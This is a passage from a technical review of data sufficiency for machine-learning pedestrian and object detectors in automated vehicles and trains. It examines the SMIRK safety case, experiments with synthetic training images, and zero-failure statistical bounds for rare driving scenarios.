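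They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that range from strict (few false detections) to permissive (many). For all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, the rate was 29%. Among fully visible pedestrians, it was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. When more than three quarters of the body was hidden, these two rates rose to 26% and 62%.

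The paper doesn't convert pixels into metres. The car's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If its field of view is 45 to 50 degrees, an adult 50 metres away would be about 50 pixels tall. The detector is therefore probably at its worst at the distance where the safety requirement applies, and JAAD contains few images from that distance to improve it with.

Miss rates in snow were lower than the overall rates in 10 of the 14 combinations of size and occlusion for which the paper gives both. But the images show snow only on the ground, and most of the videos come from one of the data set's five locations, so the low rates provide little evidence about miss rates during snowfall or in other places.

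Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five requirement because they had no suitable processing pipeline, and they did not collect the missing images. Their study is good evidence that explicit requirements can expose gaps in a data set, but it does not contain a completed data argument.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in Pro-SiVIC, an industrial driving simulator. They believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS without help from its creators. The software, the 185 GB of data and the safety case are all public. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

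A simulated radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the detection is physically plausible. If the object passes all the checks, the car brakes with full force.

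The anomaly detector is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. In its hazard analysis, the team treats this as seriously as a missed pedestrian, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't undo an emergency stop.

SMIRK's operational design domain is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, green fields on both sides and no other traffic. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish the whole safety case.

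Some of the safety requirements follow from this ODD. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so it makes sense to require detection up to 80 metres. The required accuracy of 93% has a weaker basis. It comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and tests confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it. The tests show that the target is feasible, but not that a system that meets it is safe.

### Replacing the word "sufficient"

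SMIRK has 20 data requirements: seven for relevance, seven for completeness, three for balance and three for accuracy. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues, whose five completeness requirements all specify a "sufficient" range of something. Borg's team removed the word "sufficient" to make the requirements more specific.

| Subject | Gauerhof and colleagues | Borg and colleagues |
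|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sufficient range within the ODD | Complete range within the ODD |
| Pedestrians | Sufficient range within the ODD | All types in the ODD |
| Distance | Sufficient range, up to what the decision software needs | All distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Occlusion | Sufficient range of levels | Different levels |
| Effects of system failures | Sufficient range of examples | A range of examples |

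The first three changes are improvements, because an assessor can look for a missing type of pedestrian or a missing distance. The last two weaken the requirements. Two levels of occlusion would count as "different levels", but under the old wording an assessor could have objected that two were not sufficient. None of the new versions specifies a number of images either.

Requiring "all types" is also realistic only because the team took its types from the simulator's catalogue of objects rather than from traffic or accident statistics about who walks along rural roads. The catalogue contains eight human figures: three women and three men in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Nobody could write such a list for a real road, so a team would probably have to return to a word like "sufficient" and justify it.

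### The inspections behind the requirements

To justify the data requirements, as needed for claim G3.2, the team held a *Fagan inspection*, a formal document review with fixed steps. The document's writers explained its structure and gave each reviewer a checklist and a perspective suited to the reviewer's expertise. Each reviewer then worked through the document alone. Two weeks later, everyone met online to discuss the whole document and record the problems. After the writers corrected the document, the reviewers who had raised each problem checked the result.

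An earlier inspection of the system requirements led to two new requirements, that the detector find pedestrians of any size and that it find pedestrians of any appearance. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. The same approach can estimate how many conditions two hazard analyses have both missed. But the paper gives neither the estimate nor the number of problems, so readers can't judge how thorough the inspections were.

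The reviewers all worked in automotive research and development, and they came from the organisations that wrote the paper. This is normal for an internal review, but a safety assessor would want an outside reviewer to ask, for example, why the ODD allows a construction worker but no roadworks.

### What the data contain

Each of the eight pedestrian figures appears in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, in every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road towards or away from the car. In 100 additional scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road.

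Few teams working with real images could fill a grid like this. Even so, the data do not quite meet the requirements:

- One requirement asks for every pace from standing still to running, but the slowest speed in the scenarios is one metre per second. The team's evidence is that the boxes around the pedestrians vary in shape, which suggests moving arms and legs but can't show that anybody is standing still.
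- The only occlusion occurs at the edge of the picture, where the frame cuts off part of the body. The ODD contains nothing else that could hide a pedestrian.
- The description of the data includes no images with sensor faults, although the team kept the requirement for them.

The data set contains no stationary pedestrians. This gap matters less because SMIRK brakes for them in the later system tests. But Borg and colleagues call stationary pedestrians difficult for some detection systems, so an assessor should not have to learn about the gap from those tests.

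The other validation evidence is simpler than it would be for real images. The team checked relevance by reviewing the code that generates the scenes. It relied mostly on the simulator's exact position for every pedestrian to establish accuracy, and checked a sample by hand.

The team wanted the pedestrians in its data to resemble those killed in Swedish road accidents, but raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. In the whole data set, 12.5% of the pedestrians are children, 50% are men and 37.5% are women. Among pedestrians killed in Swedish road accidents, 12% are under 20, 57% are men and 31% are women. Using fatal accidents as the reference is defensible because it reflects where the harm occurs. However, the proportions in the data hold only for the three data sets combined.

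### The child in the verification data

The team gave each data set its own figures.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test data | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification data | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

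The detector therefore learned what a pedestrian looks like from three adults, although one requirement is that the data include all types of pedestrians. The three sets meet this requirement together, but none meets it alone. Borg and colleagues make their sufficiency claim for all three sets but use a single list of requirements, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to each set or to the three combined.

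They chose this split because images within this ODD vary little. The same figure on the same empty road looks almost the same in every scenario, so a detector could do well on familiar figures without recognising new ones. Unfamiliar figures make the test harder and more informative. The detector passed this test for the child, finding 99.4% of the children within 80 metres and missing 0.81% of those within 50 metres. Beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply, it missed 24%.

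The split is therefore a sensible use of a small catalogue but a poor model for a real project. The result concerns one boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. If the detector had failed, the team could have moved him into the development data but would then have had no other child to test with. A team with real images can put different children into all three sets. SMIRK's team could also have written a separate requirement for each set, such as "several types of adult" for development and "types absent from development" for verification. An assessor could then have discussed whether three adults were enough.

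### Test results

Engineers who had not taken part in developing the model tested it on the verification data, which contain 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
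| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9%, and 98.0% remained after the anomaly detector's check. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well below the 50-centimetre limit.

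SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, with or without its anomaly detector, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. One requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test reports use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences have two or more misses, which meets only the 3% limit. Without it, SMIRK meets the 1% limit but produces too many false detections. The 3% may be a deliberate correction or a misprint, and Borg and colleagues don't explain it.

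The system also misses pedestrians at the edge of the picture more often than average. The verification data contain 1,031 images in which the frame cuts off part of the pedestrian. The detector alone missed 165 of these people, or 16%, and the complete system missed 22%. The detector's misses within 50 metres also total 165, so probably all of them were of this kind. The overall miss rate stays low because such images are rare. The log of known errors includes this problem. It may do little harm if the pedestrian is fully in view a few frames later, but the safety case would have to show this.

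### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar people

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would brake for too many objects that aren't pedestrians. The team had set the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold on the development data to keep false detections within the limit. The only non-pedestrian object in those data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of the images. The other sets contained cones, spheres and pyramids, and the pedestrian detector classified many of them as pedestrians, exceeding the limit by a factor of two to four.

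The anomaly detector solves this problem. It is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and its reconstructions are poor when the image differs from its training images. The team rejects any object with a large reconstruction error, which removed all the cones, spheres, cubes and pyramids from both test sets.

The anomaly detector also removed people, causing 2,762 additional misses on the verification data, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 13 were images of the woman, 203 were of the child and 2,546 were of the construction worker. None of the three appeared in the development data, but the worker's clothes presumably look least like the ordinary clothes of the three adults who did.

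The paper doesn't give a separate miss rate for the worker within 50 metres, but one can estimate it. The three figures go through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the images at that distance. On this estimate, the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. The average stays within the limit only because the system missed the woman and the child much less often. The inspection had added a requirement to find pedestrians whatever their appearance, and this result appears to violate it. The error log covers partly visible pedestrians and distant children but not the worker.

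An anomaly detector trained on images of only three people cannot reliably distinguish an unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar person. Images of a worker in the development data would probably have helped. The team's data split did expose this weakness, however, because both networks might have treated a worker who appeared in every set as normal.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal the weakness. The team selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the moving car, too close for it to stop. SMIRK also ignored the shapes in all 13 scenarios that contained them.

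Only four of the 25 scenarios include the worker. If the system had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each, it would still pass all four about 69% of the time. The six figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs. The listed scenarios contain only 21 of them, although the paper describes the scenarios as covering every pair of conditions. One of the missing pairs is a child coming straight towards the car.

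### From eight figures to an open road

For SMIRK, the simulator is both the source of the data and the place where the system operates. The images are therefore relevant almost by definition, and the labels are nearly perfect. Everything that appears is scripted, so the probability of meeting a type of situation absent from the data (the unseen mass) can be close to zero. SMIRK therefore largely avoids the hardest parts of a data argument for a real car. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to real systems, but name data management as one of the two AMLAS stages that would change most.

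The full grid would soon become too large even within the simulator. If two pedestrians could appear at once, the 4,928 scenarios would become about 12 million pairs, which would produce more than 400,000 GB of data at the present rate per scenario.

Objects that aren't pedestrians are a further difficulty. A real camera records dogs, bins, statues and posters of people without anyone having to specify them, but the only such objects in SMIRK's simulated data are five geometric shapes, so the evidence against ghost braking is thin. The SMIRK safety case describes how to write data requirements for these negative examples in a simulator as an open question.

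SMIRK shows that a team can complete every element of the AMLAS pattern when it can list everything in the ODD. The completed argument still contained significant errors, which readers can find because the team published its data and results in detail. SMIRK gives no reason to expect that a team could complete the argument for a city, where the possible pedestrians and objects cannot all be listed.

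### Driverless trains

Railways are an intermediate case. A train follows a fixed track, so its surroundings vary less than a car's, but people, animals and fallen trees can still appear on the line. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) outlines how to argue that an obstacle detector for a driverless train is safe, but does not present a finished case.

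Their main proposal for the data is to divide the ODD into many *micro-ODDs*, an idea from earlier work. Each is a small, precisely described set of conditions with its own requirement. The team checks that the training data represent it properly and that the detector performs well in it. In SMIRK, a construction worker within 50 metres could have been a micro-ODD, and testing it separately would have exposed the high miss rate. The method does not specify which micro-ODDs to list or how many images each needs.

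Thomas and Conrad do not think such measures are enough for most safety-critical uses. They expect a learned component on its own to reach only a low level of safety integrity, so the system around it has to compensate for the remaining errors. It might combine different kinds of detector, compare their results with a map, or monitor the inputs for anything unusual. SMIRK's anomaly detector does the last of these, but its treatment of the construction worker shows that a monitor trained on the same data as the detector can have the same gap.

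The railway discussion also lacks an agreed target. In one research project, the system is allowed to fail in 1% of the cases in which it has to act. Another approach is to require the system to perform as well as a human driver, but estimates of human performance differ greatly. Assuming one error per thousand hours would set a demanding standard, whereas a recent accident study suggests that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A team that doesn't know which standard applies can't say how much data it needs.

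### More recent cases

Later papers have extended this work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) covers an object detector for automated valet parking, and part of its safety argument addresses whether the data are appropriate. Like SMIRK's empty road, a car park is a small ODD, though a real car park has more variety. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Assuring such a system is a different problem from showing that a set of labelled images is sufficient.

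*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into driving actions. Its survey of earlier safety cases for learned vehicle components includes SMIRK alongside one for predicting the paths of other road users and one for reinforcement learning. Of these three, only SMIRK concerns detecting objects in camera images.

Companies may have written much fuller data arguments for cars on public roads, but they have good reasons to keep them private. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a simulated car. They report that legal discussions can stall such a project completely, and that they could publish only after removing most of the information about which partner contributed what.

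## Evidence from experiments on filling data gaps

When a coverage count or a worked safety case shows that the data lack a condition, a team usually tries to fill the gap, expecting either a better detector or a test set that reveals more faults. There have been few experiments to test these expectations for conditions that are rare on real roads.

### A proposal for a complete cycle

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, describe a way to find gaps from requirements and fill them with synthetic images. The authors work at Bosch and the University of Kassel. A team starts with a trained detector and generates test images for combinations of conditions in the ODD. It uses small combinations at first and larger ones only where safety depends on them. For each condition o, it then checks whether

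P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here s is the detector's performance under the condition, τ is the lowest acceptable performance, and α is the highest chance the team will tolerate that s falls below τ. If the condition is heavy rain at night, with τ = 0.90 and α = 0.05, the team must be 95% sure that the detector scores at least 0.90 in that weather.

A condition can fail this check because the detector performs badly on it or because the team has too few test images to tell. More test images solve only the second problem. If the detector performs badly, the team generates training images of the condition, retrains the detector and repeats the cycle.

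The paper by Moustafa and colleagues contains no experiment. They write in the abstract that the approach "effectively mitigates model limitations", but they present no detector, data set or measurement to support this. They still plan to study how their synthetic images differ from real ones, and both halves of the cycle depend on the answer.

They also argue that small errors in a rare condition can significantly raise the overall risk. This contradicts their formula, which weights each condition by its probability, as the sum for F does.

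### Stop signs in snow and railways in fog

In *defect-based testing*, software engineers list types of defect, such as division by zero, and look for inputs that would reveal them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply the idea to test data for perception. A team chooses a measure of data quality, such as projection coverage, and adds data where the existing data falls short on that measure. If the model's score drops on the new data, the team has found a weakness. It then repeats the process with another measure to look for other types of defect.

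The experiments on filling data gaps used a stop-sign recogniser and a network that marks railway tracks in images. The railway network's score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover together, averaged over the categories.

| Change to the test images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with added snow | 3.33% missed | 32.6% missed |
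| Stop signs altered to activate unused combinations of neurons | 3.33% missed | 98.33% missed |
| Railway scenes with added fog | 57.68% overlap | 43.87% overlap |
| Railway scenes with random pixel noise | 57.89% overlap | 4.83% overlap |

The railway data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, which is almost complete pairwise coverage. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog did not affect the count. Sahu and Carlan noticed the gap themselves and added artificial fog to all 1,000 test images.

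These results show that a model can fail under a condition that a nearly full coverage table omits. The experiments did not compare the process with other ways of choosing test images, such as picking the same number at random, so they do not show that it finds more faults. The new images were also all synthetic alterations of old ones.

The rule for recognising good test data is also a problem, because it rates images as good when they lower the score, even if nobody could read them. This makes the miss rate of 98.33% suspicious, and the paper doesn't report whether people could still recognise the signs. Snow is more plausible, but the 32.6% figure measures the recogniser's response to snow generated by one program. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that further research has to establish whether synthetic test data are usable.

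They also added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs, which reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9% of the remaining images. They don't report how many images the monitor rejected. If it rejected nine out of ten snowy signs, the car would recognize almost no signs in snow, despite the low miss rate.

### Whether coverage predicts failures

Researchers could test whether coverage predicts fault finding by counting the faults revealed by test sets of equal size but different coverage. Most of the available results concern coverage of a network's internal activity, and they are discouraging. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes an earlier study of image classifiers in which geometric diversity, a measure of how much the test images differ from one another, was better at finding faults than criteria based on internal activity and took less computing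 time.

*M³-Test* runs a complete library of altered inputs and records every failure, which shows how many failures a smaller test set would have found. A driving team with a simulator could do the same for a small grid of, say, 1,000 combinations and check whether a pairwise subset finds most of the failures. The check matters because combination testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) points out.

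*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a failure analysis in which the training set with greater coverage produced the better model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), at Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, caution against relying on coverage alone. In ordinary software, one occurrence of a faulty combination is enough to reveal many faults, but a learning algorithm adjusts its model through repetition, so a single example may have no effect.

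One pilot study measured how often each combination occurred in an open-source data set, then trained several classical machine-learning algorithms with different amounts of imbalance. The imbalance sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. The study used only one data set and did not test an image detector, but its results are a reason not to assume that equal numbers of examples for every combination are best.

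A coverage table can also group images that the detector processes very differently. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, trained a small network on CityPersons, a public set of pedestrian images. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten channels inside the network responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases before the masking and in 5% to 25% after it.

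The network had therefore learned features that depend on seeing people's legs. A team could fill the cell for "half-hidden pedestrians" entirely with people whose upper bodies are behind signs, and never test what happens when a parked car hides the legs. The experiment identifies a possible weakness but doesn't show how many more pedestrians the network missed after the masking. Burton and colleagues conclude that a team has to argue separately that its test data can reveal the relevant faults and that the data represent the input domain.

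### Adding real recordings

The ideal experiment on rare conditions would add real images of one condition in known increments and measure detection in that condition after each addition. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (NVIDIA, 2025) comes close for bad weather. Its main subject is synthetic video, but it also includes detectors trained only on real recordings. The table shows scores for detecting vehicles with one camera in real recordings, using a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance. In the synthetic columns, training used equal numbers of real and synthetic clips.

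| Test condition | 2,000 real clips | 2,000 real, plus synthetic | 20,000 real clips | 20,000 real, plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| Rain | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.432 | 0.468 |
| Fog | 0.265 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.442 |
| Night | 0.285 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.478 |

Increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the detector's score in fog from 0.265 to 0.418. The overall score rose by about as much, and the score in fog stayed below it, by 0.034 with 2,000 clips and 0.041 with 20,000. More data helped in every condition, but a team that needs the detector to work as well in fog as elsewhere would probably have to add foggy clips specifically. The result comes from one type of detector and one company's recordings. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of foggy clips, so a team can't use it to calculate how many are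 enough.

Rare objects are harder to study because few data sets contain them. *SearchAD* (2026) lists 90 classes that are rare in driving images, and only one of the data sets it compares has at least one example of each.

The number of examples a team needs also depends on the model. In *STELLAR* (2026), researchers enlarged a driving perception model from 25 million to 96 million parameters, and its average precision on difficult classes such as strollers, animals and traffic cones rose by 5.5%. Enlarging the model to 483 million parameters raised average precision on these classes by another 7.9%. An amount of data that is enough for a large model may therefore be too little for a smaller one that has to run on a car's computer.

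### Synthetic images in training

Researchers can measure the benefit of synthetic training images by training one detector with them and another without, then testing both on real images. The comparison is fair only if both detectors receive the same amount of training. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that earlier studies often did not meet this condition. Those studies trained one detector on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real data, for half as long in total.

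Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on nuScenes, a public driving data set with 28,130 training samples. A detector trained only on real data had a mean average precision of 34.5 out of 100. Training it for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) raised this to 38.4. Detectors trained with synthetic driving video from four earlier generators, also with doubled training, scored between 35.4 and 38.1, all below the detector trained longer on real data alone.

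Their own system, Dream4Drive, inserts three-dimensional models of objects into real video. A generative model then redraws the scene so that shadows and reflections fit. They used seven scenes and ten types of object to make 420 samples, and also tested a version that pasted in the objects without redrawing the scene. These are the scores at a higher image resolution:

| Training data | Standard training | Doubled | Tripled |
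|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 36.1 | 42.2 | 43.1 |
| Real, plus pasted objects | 40.1 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| Real, plus redrawn scenes | 40.7 | 43.6 | 44.5 |

With standard training, crude pasting produced most of the gain, so images can help in training without looking realistic. When training was tripled, pasting no longer helped, but the redrawn scenes still added 1.4 points. This gain is probably not due to chance, because three different choices of scenes gave scores within 0.2 points of each other. More synthetic data did not produce a better detector, since using 35 scenes instead of seven lowered the score after tripled training from 44.5 to 43.6.

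Because the overall score is an average, it can also rise while detection of some classes gets worse. After training was tripled, the overall score improved and average precision for buses rose from 0.367 to 0.408, but for bicycles it fell from 0.454 to 0.439. A team with a safety requirement about cyclists would have made its detector worse at meeting that requirement. Zeng and colleagues also added versions of the scenes in rain and at night, which raised the overall score by another 0.3 points. They report this gain for the whole validation set, so it doesn't show whether detection improved in rain or at night.

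The NVIDIA results do separate these conditions. The system takes the road layout and vehicle positions from a real recording and generates the same scene in different weather or light. Adding synthetic video to 2,000 real clips raised the score in fog by 0.043, and adding it to 20,000 raised the score by 0.024. Increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the score by 0.153, about three and a half times the gain from adding synthetic video to the smaller set.

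Part of the gain from synthetic data may come from extra training. The paper defines the mix by the number of clips per epoch, so adding one synthetic clip for each real clip doubles the length of each epoch. The experiments on detecting lane markings have a better comparison because they also test the same number of additional clips made with simple image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. In fog, the score was 0.524 with real data alone, 0.551 with the filters and 0.572 with generated video, so the filters achieved about half of the improvement.

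The paper describes improvements at all data scales, for both single-camera and multi-camera detectors, but the results in its table are more mixed. With six cameras, the score in fog rose from 0.320 to 0.328 with half as many synthetic clips as real ones, but fell to 0.317 with equal numbers.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* also reports that adding synthetic video to 1,000 hand-labelled clips gave roughly the same performance as using 9.3 times as many real clips. The system had generated the synthetic video from the maps and object positions of 52,000 other real recordings, so a team that owns only 1,000 recordings can't expect the same benefit.

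Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, compared 13 detectors with different proportions of synthetic images from a game engine. They used 4,200 real images for training and tuning, and tested the detectors on 517 others. Adding 2,100 synthetic images improved detection, but adding 4,200 introduced differences from real scenes that offset the benefit. Most detectors still struggled with roadside stalls and railings, two of the unusual objects the data set was meant to cover. All the real images came from 85 kilometres of driving in one Chinese county in February, so the best proportion may differ elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy peaked with four synthetic images for every real one.

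The number of synthetic images and their weight in training are separate choices. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) covered four detection tasks, each with between 32 and 512 real examples. Synthetic images always had half the weight in training, however many there were, and performance improved steadily as their number grew.

Results outside driving are also mixed. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that synthetic images of a rare defect in magnetic tiles helped a classifier find more real defects, but that too many could distort training. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that, for images of physical trauma, increasing the proportion of synthetic images did not reliably help.

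Replacing all real images with synthetic ones works less well. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) compares detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images with detectors trained on up to 160 real ones. On familiar types of test image, one family of detectors trained only on synthetic data did no better, at best, than beat a version trained on a tenth of the real data. Mixing synthetic and real images reduced the number of real images needed.

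### The gap between simulated and real images

Synthetic images can differ from real ones in appearance, such as colour or motion blur, and in content, such as where pedestrians stand. Their labels can also follow different rules. A simulator may label a pedestrian even when only one foot is visible, while a person labelling a photograph might miss it.

One way to measure the gap is to train a detector on real images and run it on synthetic copies of real scenes. *WorldLens* (2025) uses this method to compare driving-video generators. Zeng and colleagues applied it to Dream4Drive by generating a copy of the whole nuScenes validation set. The detector's mean average precision was 36.1 on the real images and 24.4 on the copies, about a third lower.

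Such a drop has two possible causes. The generator may have distorted some objects or left them out, in which case the detector was right not to report them. Or the objects may be clear to a person, but the detector may miss them because it is sensitive to small differences in texture. Someone has to look at the images to tell which cause applies.

Even if a detector misses 10% of the signs in both a real test set and its synthetic copy, it may miss different signs in each. The simulator would then match the real failure rate without showing which real signs the detector misses. An engineer who wants to use the simulator to find dangerous situations would therefore need to compare the results sign by sign.

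Synthetic images can also be too easy for a classifier to recognise. In the study of trauma images, the researchers selected about 50 of the best synthetic examples from each of several generators. Classifiers trained on real images recognised these more often than they did matching real examples. If this also happens with driving images, a detector that passes a test on synthetic images could still fail on the road.

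The gap is probably largest for rare conditions. Generative models learn from recordings and, according to the NVIDIA paper, often struggle to produce events that recordings seldom contain, such as accidents. A team therefore needs synthetic images most where there are the fewest real images for training the generator and checking its output.

### When a synthetic image may fill a cell

For development data, a team can provisionally fill a cell with synthetic images and then measure the effect. It should compare detectors given equal training with and without the synthetic images, test them on real images of the condition, and check that detection of other classes has not become worse. This requires some real images of the condition, but a set too small for training may still be large enough to detect a big improvement. If there are none, the team can test only on the most similar real condition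 and has to explain why the result applies to the missing condition.

For verification data, realism is an assumption of the test. If a detector finds 99% of synthetic stop signs in freezing fog, the result is evidence about real freezing fog only if the images resemble it in the ways that affect the detector. To count a synthetic image as covering a cell, the team should therefore show that:

- The image contains the stated condition at the stated level, and its label is correct.
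- The scene could occur in the ODD, and the image has the characteristics of the vehicle's own camera.
- The detector succeeds and fails on the same scenes in real and synthetic versions, for conditions where both exist.
- There is a reason to expect the same agreement in the condition that has no real images.

The last point is the hardest because good agreement in daytime fog and on clear nights doesn't establish agreement in fog at night, when headlights light up the fog itself.

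*RBT4DNN* (2025) shows how people can check part of this. It generates test images from written requirements and runs them through neural networks. For each case, several authors independently judged whether 30 randomly chosen failing images were realistic and met the condition in the requirement. A failure on an image that doesn't meet the condition is a false alarm. The paper estimates the rate of false alarms by multiplying the share of images that don't meet the condition by the share of tests that fail. If 10% of images don't meet it and 20% of tests fail, about 2% of all tests are false alarms. Because the sample is only 30 images, nearly 10% of the failing images could be unsuitable even if all 30 were suitable.

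A safety team also needs to inspect images that the detector handled correctly. A false alarm takes up some of the engineers' time, but if synthetic fog is too thin, the detector passes, and the team counts the cell as filled and misses the weakness. For the same reason, synthetic failures are more useful than synthetic passes. The stop-sign recogniser's failures in artificial snow are a good reason to photograph real signs in snow. If it had passed, the team would still not know how it performs in a real snowstorm.

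Coverage tables should count real and synthetic images separately, so that an assessor can see which cells contain no real images. The team should also avoid using the same generator for training and verification. A detector trained on a generator's fog may do well on more of that fog without having improved in real fog.

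## What statistics can show about rare scenarios

Suppose a team photographs ten real stop signs that are half hidden by branches and were not used in development, and the detector finds all ten. The team can calculate the highest miss rate that would still give the detector a reasonable chance of this result.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

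(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten encounters, the limit is 26%, so a detector that misses a quarter of half-hidden signs is still compatible with the result. For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

The table shows how many encounters without a miss the team needs. The figures in the last column apply if the car meets the scenario once per 100,000 km and the team doesn't look for it deliberately.

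| Miss rate to be shown, at most | Encounters without a miss | Unselected driving |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 1 million km |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9 million km |
| 1% | 299 | 30 million km |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 million km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 billion km |

These numbers are the minimum, and a good detector may still fail the test. One that misses 2% of the signs meets a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 encounters without a miss. The team can instead allow some misses, for example at most two in 124 encounters, which gives the same 95% confidence. The same detector then passes 55% of the time. The team has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because if it keeps adding them until the detector passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

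Testing more conditions also raises the number of encounters needed in each. The stop-sign detector has to work in more than 800 combinations of conditions. With 59 encounters for each, a detector that misses slightly more than 5% in every combination would pass in about 40 of them. To be 95% sure that no such combination passes, the team needs 189 encounters in each, or about 150,000 in total.

### What counts as one encounter

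Successive video frames of one sign are not independent trials, and counting them as independent makes the upper limit on the miss rate far too low. Suppose a team records 100 encounters with 50 frames each and the detector misses nothing. Treating the 5,000 frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.06%. If the detector nearly always succeeds or fails on a whole encounter, the team has only about 100 independent trials, and the limit is about 3%.

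Statisticians can adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. With ρ = 0.9, the 5,000 frames give as much information as 111 independent frames. But the team can't estimate ρ from a run without misses, because every result is the same. It is safer to count each encounter once and to define beforehand what a miss is, such as failing to find the sign in time for the car to stop.

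Encounters can depend on one another too. A test car that passes the same branch every day for a month has 30 encounters with one branch. Thirty branches in one town are better, but they may all come from the same species of tree and hide the same design of sign. The bound applies only to the population of encounters the team sampled.

A count of successes also covers only one version of the detector, so a team that retrains after a failure can't simply keep its earlier count. But it can run the new version on the recorded encounters, provided that the camera is the same and the developers have not used the recordings. This makes testing a detector cheaper than testing a whole car, whose decisions change what happens next. However, if the team tries many versions and keeps the one that passes, the recordings gradually stop being an independent test.

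### The mileage argument

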